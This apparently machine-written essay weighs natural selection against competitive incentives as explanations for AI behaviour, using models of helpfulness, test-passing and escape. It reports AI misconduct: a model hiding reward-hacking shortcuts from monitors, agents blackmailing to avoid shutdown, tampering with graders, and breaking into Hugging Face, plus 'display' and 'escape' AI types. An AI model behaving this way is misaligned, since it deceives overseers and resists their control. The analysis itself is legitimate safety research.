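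They also accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through the argument. Hendrycks uses Lewontin's minimal conditions, which dog breeding satisfies, to show that AIs will undergo natural selection, but relies on wild animals to show that it produces selfishness. The accusation is fair, because the minimal definition covers both domesticated animals like spaniels and wild ones like cuckoos, so we can't use it to predict which of them AIs will resemble.

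Fierce competition doesn't make selection blind either. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich are right that competition can reward caution. But Pan Am's bankruptcy is also an example of selection, since a careless airline disappeared. AI failures can also be harder to notice than plane crashes, since a company might never learn that its AI had given it bad advice for a year. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its workings are opaque.

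They grant that competition can produce results nobody intended. Explaining such results doesn't require selection. No driver wants a traffic jam, but drivers' ordinary reasons for taking the same road explain it. The disasters in Armstrong and colleagues' model are unintended in the same way.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied that developers aren't the only ones who select AI traits. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that even if AI companies select for docility, "downstream platforms may select for engagement, virality, or evasion of filters", and adversaries may select for the ability to attack. Traits that a developer removed could therefore return. Boudry answers that these users are still breeding AIs for human purposes, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, so the harm would come from the pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution. Boudry adds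 that breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, as they did with dogs, rather than one selfish kind.

Boudry's answer works for the traits these users have in mind. If a criminal picks an AI because it evades filters, that purpose fully explains the choice. But a video site that picks whichever AI keeps people watching longest may get one that makes them anxious. The site's purpose explains why it measured viewing time. To explain the anxiety, we also need to know that anxious people watch for longer, which the site may never have discovered. The variety of breeders is also less reassuring if most want the same thing. Dog owners disagree about size and temperament, but nearly every video site wants people to keep watching.

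### Traits that nobody chose

Suppose 200 online shops use AI agents to write their product descriptions. The agents in half of the shops exaggerate a little. The owners never read the descriptions and don't know that the agents differ. Exaggeration brings in sales, so in one year 10 of the exaggerating shops close, compared with 30 of the honest ones. Exaggerating shops now make up 90 of the remaining 160, or 56 percent. If each new shop buys the same software as a randomly chosen survivor, and the closure rates stay the same, their share reaches about 78 percent after five years.

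No owner chose exaggeration or gave up honesty out of fear of a rival. The shoppers made choices, but they wanted good products, and most would have preferred honest descriptions. An economist could still say that exaggeration is profitable. The incentive account and the selection account rely on the same advantage, but only the incentive account requires someone to notice it and act on it. In the selection account, shops without the advantage close, so the industry can change even if no shop does, as in Alchian's example of an industry that changes although no employer does. Restating the argument as competitive incentives leaves out this possibility.

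How much it loses depends on how often such cases occur. The example assumes that honest shops close three times as often as the others, but real markets usually seem to select more weakly. An owner would also probably notice that a competitor was selling more and ask why. Once owners read the descriptions and copy the ones that sell, the incentive account explains most of what follows.

Selection is therefore most likely to add to the explanation when a trait is hard to see. Soubki and colleagues found such a case inside a single model, which became deferential although its training rewarded only correct answers. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, argue that people can judge complex AI systems only "phenotypically", by how they behave, and that this limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. If an AI fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks and its developer tests it on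 10,000, the developer has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. The developer may then build the next model on this one.

Boudry replies that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by their behaviour without knowing any genetics. That is true but not very comforting. Boudry and Friederich mention that breeding sometimes reactivated a dormant gene that made potatoes poisonous. If that gene had also protected the plants from beetles, breeders who kept the healthiest plants would have spread the poison unintentionally.

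Even if testers miss a rare failure, it will spread only if it accompanies something people want. Müller and colleagues suggest one such link, a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. If the most useful AIs also tend to be the hardest to control, people who choose for usefulness will end up with less control. Researchers could test this by measuring both in the same set of models. If they found no trade-off, or found that the easily controlled models were also the most useful, choosing for usefulness would not lead to dangerous AI in this way.

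### OpenAI shelves a model

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In November, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

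These decisions count against the simplest version of the restated argument, in which fear of rivals makes every company skip precautions. OpenAI had strong competitors and still accepted a delay. A defender of the incentive account could reply that shelving the model was profitable because a misbehaving model might drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. That may be true, but if OpenAI had released the model, the same defender could have said that release was profitable because a delay might have lost customers to rivals. "Companies do what pays" explains no more than "the fittest AIs spread" if we work out what pays from what companies did. To test the account, someone would have to estimate the costs of a month's delay and of a misbehaving model before the company decides.

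The decision fits Boudry's view of AI as domesticated (bred under human control), with companies rejecting deceptive models. OpenAI looked at a model, disliked its behaviour and didn't release it. But an outsider can't tell from the release of GPT-6.2 Astra alone whether OpenAI had removed the unwanted behaviour or made it harder to detect.

Hendrycks's version is harder to judge from one decision. He accepts that some developers may be careful but expects less careful ones to outcompete them. OpenAI's delays would fit that prediction only if OpenAI lost ground because of them and the companies that gained had lower standards, and two months of history is too short to show either.

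The two accounts lead to different predictions. If incentives matter most, we should expect OpenAI to relax its standards when it loses customers because of delays, and to keep them if other companies adopt similar rules. If selection among companies matters most, OpenAI could keep its standards and still gradually lose influence over what AI is like, because users and investors would move to companies that release sooner. Incentives and selection could also operate at the same time.

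### Changing payoffs or changing what gets copied

The incentive account implies that policy should change what people gain from their choices. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers who either follow safety precautions or ignore them, and those who ignore them may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose two careful developers would each get half of a market, but a careless one would work twice as fast as a careful rival and get two-thirds. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the prize for winning the whole race, the careless developer would expect to earn less than a careful one in its place once the chance of being found out exceeds 25 percent, since three-quarters of two-thirds is a half. Inspections could therefore protect safety without closing any company.

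Sharing the prize can also change the payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to study an agreement to share the profits from extremely valuable AI. If the winner of a two-team race kept two-thirds of the prize and the loser received one-third, losing would be worth half as much as winning, so enmity would be 0.5. That was low enough to remove the danger in the earlier example. But the teams would have to trust the agreement, and the winner might be powerful enough to break it.

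The White House accord of September 2026 changes payoffs less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits would help if they let each company see how far the others had got, but audits that only a company's own board reads wouldn't do that.

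On the selection account, the way to reduce the risk is to control what gets copied. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete". That is already impossible for open models such as Qwen, which anyone can copy. Rana and Singh would have regulators first measure each system's capacity to evolve, to identify which systems need such controls. A more limited policy would stop developers from building on a model after someone finds a dangerous trait in it, and would require checking its derivatives for the same trait.

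Partial control can make matters worse, and Müller and colleagues compare it to antibiotics, which kill the weaker bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose 50 models deceive clumsily and 50 subtly, and a test catches 90 percent of the clumsy ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones. Of the 45 that pass, 40 are subtle. Removing more than half of the deceptive models is worthwhile, but if developers build on those that pass, the next generation will be harder to catch. A heavier fine for deception wouldn't solve this, because a company can't respond to a fine for behaviour that neither it nor the regulator can detect.

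Controlling copies has the opposite weakness, because it can leave companies' incentives unchanged. If regulators destroyed every copy of a reckless but profitable AI, companies that still wanted one could build another from scratch. The controls would delay them only for as long as rebuilding took.

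## Predictions that selection makes and incentives do not

Whether governments should change what companies gain or restrict the copying of models depends on whether incentives or selection shapes AI more. To find out, we need to predict where the two would have different effects, and purely verbal arguments rarely yield such predictions. In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen made a related complaint about Hendrycks's paper. Biologists and economists have many formal models of evolution and competition, and Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without one.

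Cowen wanted any such model to include two simple assumptions. The first is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs should evolve to please people, at least for a while. The second is that people can reward AIs according to results, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in those that shirk. Neither assumption guarantees a good outcome, since an AI can please its user through flattery. With both in a model, one could work out when pleasing people stops being an advantage.

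### Helpfulness as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026) built a model of this kind in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Its population consists of AI instances, each using a fixed amount of computing power, and a lineage is a group of instances with the same inherited policy. A generation lasts between a few months and a year. In each generation, an instance either puts everything it earns into making more instances or gives up a fraction c of that growth to help people, which Lo and Zhao call "aligned" behaviour.

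General benefits to humanity cannot make this behaviour spread. If one lineage improves public health, people may become richer and run more AI of every kind, so rival lineages share the gain without paying for it. Helping pays only if people treat the helpful instances better than the others. In the model, they do so after failures. The instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all, and this happens in each generation with probability p. People then restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The lineage can also restore its own instances, with a capacity equal to a fraction a of people's capacity. In the long run, the fastest-growing lineage is the one in which this share of instances helps people:

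f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

The formula applies when s is above one half. If the result is negative, no instance should help, and if it is above 1, all should. The term p/c, the value of helping as insurance, rises with the risk of failure and falls with the cost of helping. The other term subtracts the protection that unhelpful instances get anyway, through people's mistakes or the lineage's repairs.

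Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of generations (p = 0.02) and helping reduces an instance's growth by 10 percent (c = 0.1). If people never make mistakes and the lineage can't repair itself, f is 0.2. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure, while one that always helps grows about 5 percent less per generation in the long run than one in which a fifth of the instances help. With the same p and c, selection favours no helping if people judge correctly less than about 85.5 percent of the time. It also favours no helping, however well people judge, once the lineage's own repair capacity reaches about 20 percent of theirs.

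These thresholds assume that people offer only repairs. Lo and Zhao also consider rewards in normal times, with much more encouraging results. If people judge correctly 95 percent of the time, a reward of just over 11 percent of an instance's normal growth is enough to make helping the best policy for every instance. Customers already pay for useful AI every month, so this version of the model may be closer to today's market. It supports Cowen's optimism as long as customers can distinguish useful AIs from those that only seem useful.

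Even a helpful lineage may stop helping. A growing AI population can spread a fixed amount of human repair too thinly, and people who don't judge AIs still benefit from the judgements of those who do. A lineage may also help too little to prevent human decline. Humans came out ahead in 52 percent of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures.

The formula is a theorem, so no observation of real AIs could refute it, but observations could show that it doesn't apply to them. Researchers could estimate s by asking operators to rate their AI systems for helpfulness, then checking which ones the operators restored first after outages. They could estimate a by counting the systems that recovered without human help. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that such quantities are hard to estimate and treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. A more basic doubt is about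 the assumption that copies of the same model choose independently whether to help. If they all act alike in each generation, a lineage gains nothing by mixing the two behaviours.

### Copies that hedge against a common risk

The companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), applies similar reasoning to AI agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. Suppose users reward finishing the task in 80 percent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20 percent. Every copy faces the same users, and copies that make the wrong choice leave no successors. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80 percent of copies finish the task and 20 percent obey the rule, matching the odds as in Lo and Zhao's example of wet and dry years. Each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a copy that always finished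 the task would succeed 80 percent of the time.

So a copy that cared only about its own reward would behave differently from the copies that selection favours. This doesn't separate selection from incentives in practice, because a developer who feared losing every copy at once would also choose the mixture. The result also depends on its assumptions. If the copies have the same users in only half of the generations, the best share for the task rises from 80 to 88 percent.

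Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 144 such situations. Rewards followed simulated human judgements for 20,000 rounds and depended only on finishing the task for another 3,000. Some networks learned to predict which choice would earn the reward, and those that kept practising on their whole history came close to matching the odds. Other networks learned by reinforcement, repeating whatever had earned a reward, and moved towards always making the more popular choice.

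Memory made a large difference once the rewards changed. In situations where the simulated humans had never rewarded the task, the predicting network with a full history broke the rule 12 percent of the time after about 21 exposures to each situation. Predicting networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four exposures.

The experiments are informative about learning, but they don't test selection, because no network left more copies than another. They also give some reason to doubt that language models will match the odds, since developers train them partly by reinforcement. Brennan and colleagues consider this an open question and propose testing it on an open-weight model.

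### Four places where the accounts disagree

Neither paper sets out to separate selection from incentives. Four other predictions come closer to doing so:

| | If selection among AIs dominates | If incentives dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked traits | Traits that help AIs spread become more common even if informed decision-makers dislike them | Decision-makers remove traits they know about and dislike, unless the traits pay |
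| Source of change | Some AIs replace others | Companies alter the AIs they already have |
| Variety | Change is faster where AIs differ more in traits they pass on | Companies respond to new rewards however similar their AIs are |
| Imperfect tests | Faults that tests miss become more common without anyone intending it | Faults get through mainly where someone gains by letting them through |

### The survival of GPT-4o

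The prediction about disliked traits would fail if such traits reliably declined once the people in charge knew about them. A possible counterexample is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering its users. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed its decision within 24 hours.

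OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had preferred GPT-4o and needed more time to move their work to another model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, so the protest had kept it available there for about six more months. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it each day by then. If that figure includes people with free accounts, it understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that GPT-4o remained available through the API, which lets other software use the company's models.

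Hendrycks had predicted that some AIs would survive by making people reluctant to switch them off, and GPT-4o did survive for a while because of such reluctance. But incentives explain the case at least as well, since a company that cared only about money might also have brought the model back and later withdrawn it. OpenAI knew that GPT-4o flattered users and brought it back because paying customers wanted it. By the final withdrawal, few people were using it, and Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye* (2026) notes that it was at the centre of several lawsuits, including some over deaths.

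GPT-4o also gained no successors in the extra six months. The evidence for selection would be stronger if the model's flattery had spread to later models against OpenAI's wishes. Techzine reports that OpenAI considered the switch workable because it had improved GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If those improvements included some of GPT-4o's warmth, OpenAI's engineers put it there to satisfy customers.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some users' attempts to make their own successors shortly before GPT-4o was retired. Without the model's weights, they could only imitate its manner. If OpenAI had published the weights, these users could have kept the original. Traits that developers dislike therefore have a better chance of spreading among open models, where no developer can withdraw every copy.

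A website that shares open models could test this by asking all its visitors whether they dislike flattery, then showing a random half of them each model's flattery score. If those who dislike flattery avoid the flattering models once they see the scores, informed choice is working against flattery. If they download the same models, a researcher would still need to check whether something else about those models makes up for it.

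### Replacement and revision

If selection dominates, AI behaviour should change mostly because some lineages gain users at the expense of others. If most of the change over several years and several traits came from companies revising their own models, that would count against selection. A finding that most of it came from users switching would be harder to interpret. Customers who switch to an honest assistant because they value honesty are responding to an incentive, but their switching also counts as selection in the Price equation. To favour selection over incentives, researchers would need to find that some lineages replaced others because of a trait that the people switching had not noticed.

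Nobody has measured this split for AI behaviour, but indirect evidence suggests that revision accounts for more of the change. In manufacturing, change within firms usually contributes more to productivity growth than shifts between firms. Rival AI developers catch up with one another within months, and developers on Hugging Face relabel licences in consistent directions as they adapt one another's models. If the unit is the lineage, OpenAI was also revising its own product when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

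Lo and Zhao's coevolution model gives another reason to expect little replacement in the near future. In one set of simulations, humans first used penalties and rewards to make most AIs helpful, and then stopped. Selection then reduced helpfulness towards the level that the new conditions favoured, but the median time to get close to that level was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. Larger differences in growth would speed this up, as would the much shorter AI generations that Hendrycks expects, provided that new versions also displaced their rivals that quickly.

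### Variety and the speed of change

Hendrycks cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. In the earlier example, Cedar flattered in 20 percent of its answers and Maple in 40 percent, and users' movement towards Maple raised average flattery by 2 percentage points. If the two had flattered in 28 and 32 percent instead, the average would still have started at 30 percent. But if each additional point of flattery had the same effect on growth, users' movement would have raised the average by only 0.08 points, one twenty-fifth as much.

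Selection's contribution to change is larger in more varied markets as a matter of arithmetic, so observing this would prove little. The test is whether the total change, including companies' revisions, is also larger in those markets. If advertising made flattery profitable, then under the incentive account even two identical assistants would become more flattering as their owners responded. Rapid change in markets with almost no initial variety would therefore be evidence against selection. Selection also requires the variety to be heritable. If flattery depended on accidents in each training run, a varied market should change no faster than a uniform one.

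Researchers could study this using families of open models, because they can test both the parents and their derivatives. They would need to allow for imitation, since a company surrounded by very different rivals also has more ideas to copy. For now, the clearest evidence that variety matters comes from inside training, and it concerns the range of behaviour a model tries out, not variety among competing AIs. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, suggest that many models finish training without learning certain ways of cheating because they never happened to try them, and training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs.

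### Tests that favour whatever passes them

Lo and Zhao also model people who penalize unhelpful AIs, with imperfect tests. The compliant type in their model really helps people, at a cost of 10 percent of its growth. A display type pays 15 percent to pass every test without helping, and an escape type pays 20 percent to spread outside human control. The self-directed type does none of these things. The tests misjudge compliant and self-directed AIs 10 percent of the time, and an AI that fails loses some of its growth as a penalty. The table shows each type's growth compared with that of an AI that pays no costs or penalties:

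| Penalty for failing | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A lighter penalty doesn't make helping worthwhile, and a heavier one does too much harm to helpful AIs that fail the tests by mistake. But by Lo and Zhao's formula, even the heaviest penalty would favour compliance if the tests were wrong only 5 percent of the time. No penalty would favour compliance if passing the tests dishonestly took fewer resources than helping. A regulator using this model would therefore do better to improve the tests than to raise the penalties.

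In this model, no AI intends to deceive and no developer wants deceptive AIs. The incentive account instead predicts hidden faults mainly where a company profits from passing a test and doesn't pay for the harm they cause. Researchers could compare the two accounts by applying a new, better test to old AI models. If hidden faults were no more common in the models developers built on than in the original candidates, then screening did not favour those faults.

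A training run at Google shows how a penalty can have such an effect. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they take shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

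Those two percentages are shares of the shortcuts taken, so they don't measure how often the model took shortcuts. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often, though it may not have caused any increase in shortcuts.

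This was optimization within one training run, not selection among AIs. Google trained a single small model that was not part of any product, and no version of it gained users or copies while another lost them. Any selection was among the model's possible answers, as in Soubki and colleagues' experiment. It would have been selection among AIs if Google had trained 20 models, discarded those that openly discussed shortcuts, and built its next models from the rest.

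The distinction affects what a company should do. Google can avoid the problem by not applying this penalty to the model's reasoning, whatever its competitors do. If competition among AIs had led the model to hide its shortcuts, one careful company might only fall behind the others. The case still counts against an incentive account that considers only what developers want, since nobody at Google intended this result.

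### Motivations that training reinforces

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model describes this process within training. Its units are "cognitive patterns", computations in an AI that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. For example, a coding agent may be rewarded for passing automatic tests, some of which contain mistakes. A pattern that makes the agent aim for correct code will then get less reward than one that makes it aim to pass the tests, even if the developer wanted correct code.

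Several motivations could earn the highest reward. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer has a long-term goal, such as gaining power, and behaves well in training so that the developer will release it. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower habits that together score well, such as passing tests and flattering the person who grades the answers. All three may behave the same way during training but very differently afterwards.

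The model therefore can't predict an AI's motivation from the rewards alone. Mallen and Shlegeris also consider which motivations are simplest to learn, what the AI learned from human text before reinforcement, and whether developers notice bad behaviour and change the training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the original model left out AIs' reflection on their own goals, which might be the main cause of their motivations. These additions make the model more realistic but also easier to reconcile with almost any result.

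Selection does make some specific predictions. Mallen and Shlegeris propose "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove the tendency. An AI that wants to keep its influence should refuse. Researchers could also tell an AI that the graders now reward something different. A reward-seeker that believed them should change its behaviour immediately, because it responds to incentives much as an informed employee does. An AI that is a kludge of trained habits should keep them until more training changes them. It may therefore be easier to distinguish incentives from selection inside a model than in the market.

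### Hendrycks's expectations in 2026

Hendrycks expected AIs to flatter and deceive people, preserve themselves, seek power and become hard to switch off. Researchers have since found several of these behaviours. Brennan and colleagues cite experiments in which models cheated at chess by editing the board, or used blackmail in simulated workplaces when someone threatened their goals or continued operation. They also describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 that involved about 1,200 agents. Roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems, and much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Some agents refused or held back, and some helped others without benefiting themselves.

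These results support Hendrycks's list of behaviours better than they support his explanation for it. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the OpenAI incident does not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. Training that rewarded only task completion could have produced much of it, without any competition for users. Hendrycks's argument about flattery also depends partly on training, because human graders reward answers that agree with their beliefs.

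The Darwinian part of the forecast is that AIs with more of these traits will spread further than AIs with fewer. None of these experiments measured that. A model that resorts to blackmail in a test may even spread less, if its developer sees the result and retrains it. Flattery has the best evidence of an advantage, since it helped make people loyal to GPT-4o. But OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model that flattered users less, and six months later nearly all ChatGPT users were choosing models other than GPT-4o.
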